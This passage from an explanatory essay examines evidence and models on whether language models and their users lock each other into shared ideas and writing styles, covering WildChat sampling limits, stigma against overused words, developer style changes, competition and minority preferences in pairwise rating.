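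Even a clear drop after a switch wouldn't show that the loop caused it. People may bring a new version different questions because it handles some tasks better, whether or not it learned anything from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred.

WildChat is also an unusual sample. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared it with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat contained far more experienced users and many automated requests, though Qiu and colleagues had removed most requests that followed a template. Text generation grew from 23% to 55% of WildChat conversations during the period Hicke and Tomlinson studied. In the Copilot data, individuals changed their habits very little, and most of the overall change came from new users. If the mix of people using WildChat also changed over time, the range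 of ideas could shrink or grow without anyone changing their mind.

The analysis provides even less evidence about style because it groups messages by their ideas. Two messages that make the same point in very different words would count as nearly identical.

### What the models leave out

In Wei and colleagues' main model, exposure can only draw tastes towards a style. The same is true of their versions in which tastes respond less strongly to a large gap or more slowly in some situations. Stigma, however, pushes tastes away from a style. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) predicts that people will sometimes drop a form they had begun to adopt once they recognise it as overused, which matches the history of "delve" in podcasts. If a style became less attractive as it grew more common, that would eventually limit its spread. The models may therefore describe unnoticed habits,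 such as the declining use of "is", better than well-known ones.

Developers also change styles on purpose. In the equations, a style's share in each round depends on its share in the round before, but a company can cut em dashes from its next release because users complain. A company can also change a style by accident. Two recent OpenAI models shared fewer than half of their characteristic words and patterns, which is hard to reconcile with lock-in of a particular vocabulary. A broader preference, such as one for polished, neatly structured answers, could last through such changes, but none of this work has tested that.

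When several developers compete, users who tire of one model's style can switch to another. Competition would protect less against lock-in if the companies hired the same raters, trained on the same web pages or used one another's outputs. Wei and colleagues cite research on groups of models that learn from shared data. In these groups, the effect of human choices can grow, shrink or reverse.

Finally, their main model gives all users the same tastes. They outline an extension with several groups but don't analyse it. Applied to the two-style example at τ = 2, it shows that a minority of users could revive a style that has almost disappeared. Suppose the model-typical style has almost taken over, most users are devoted to it, and the rest always prefer plain prose. If everyone chooses from many candidates, the plain style recovers as long as its supporters make up more than about 12% of users,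 because they can usually find a plain answer. If everyone compares only two answers, as raters in preference training usually do, its supporters need to make up more than half, because most pairs contain no plain answer.
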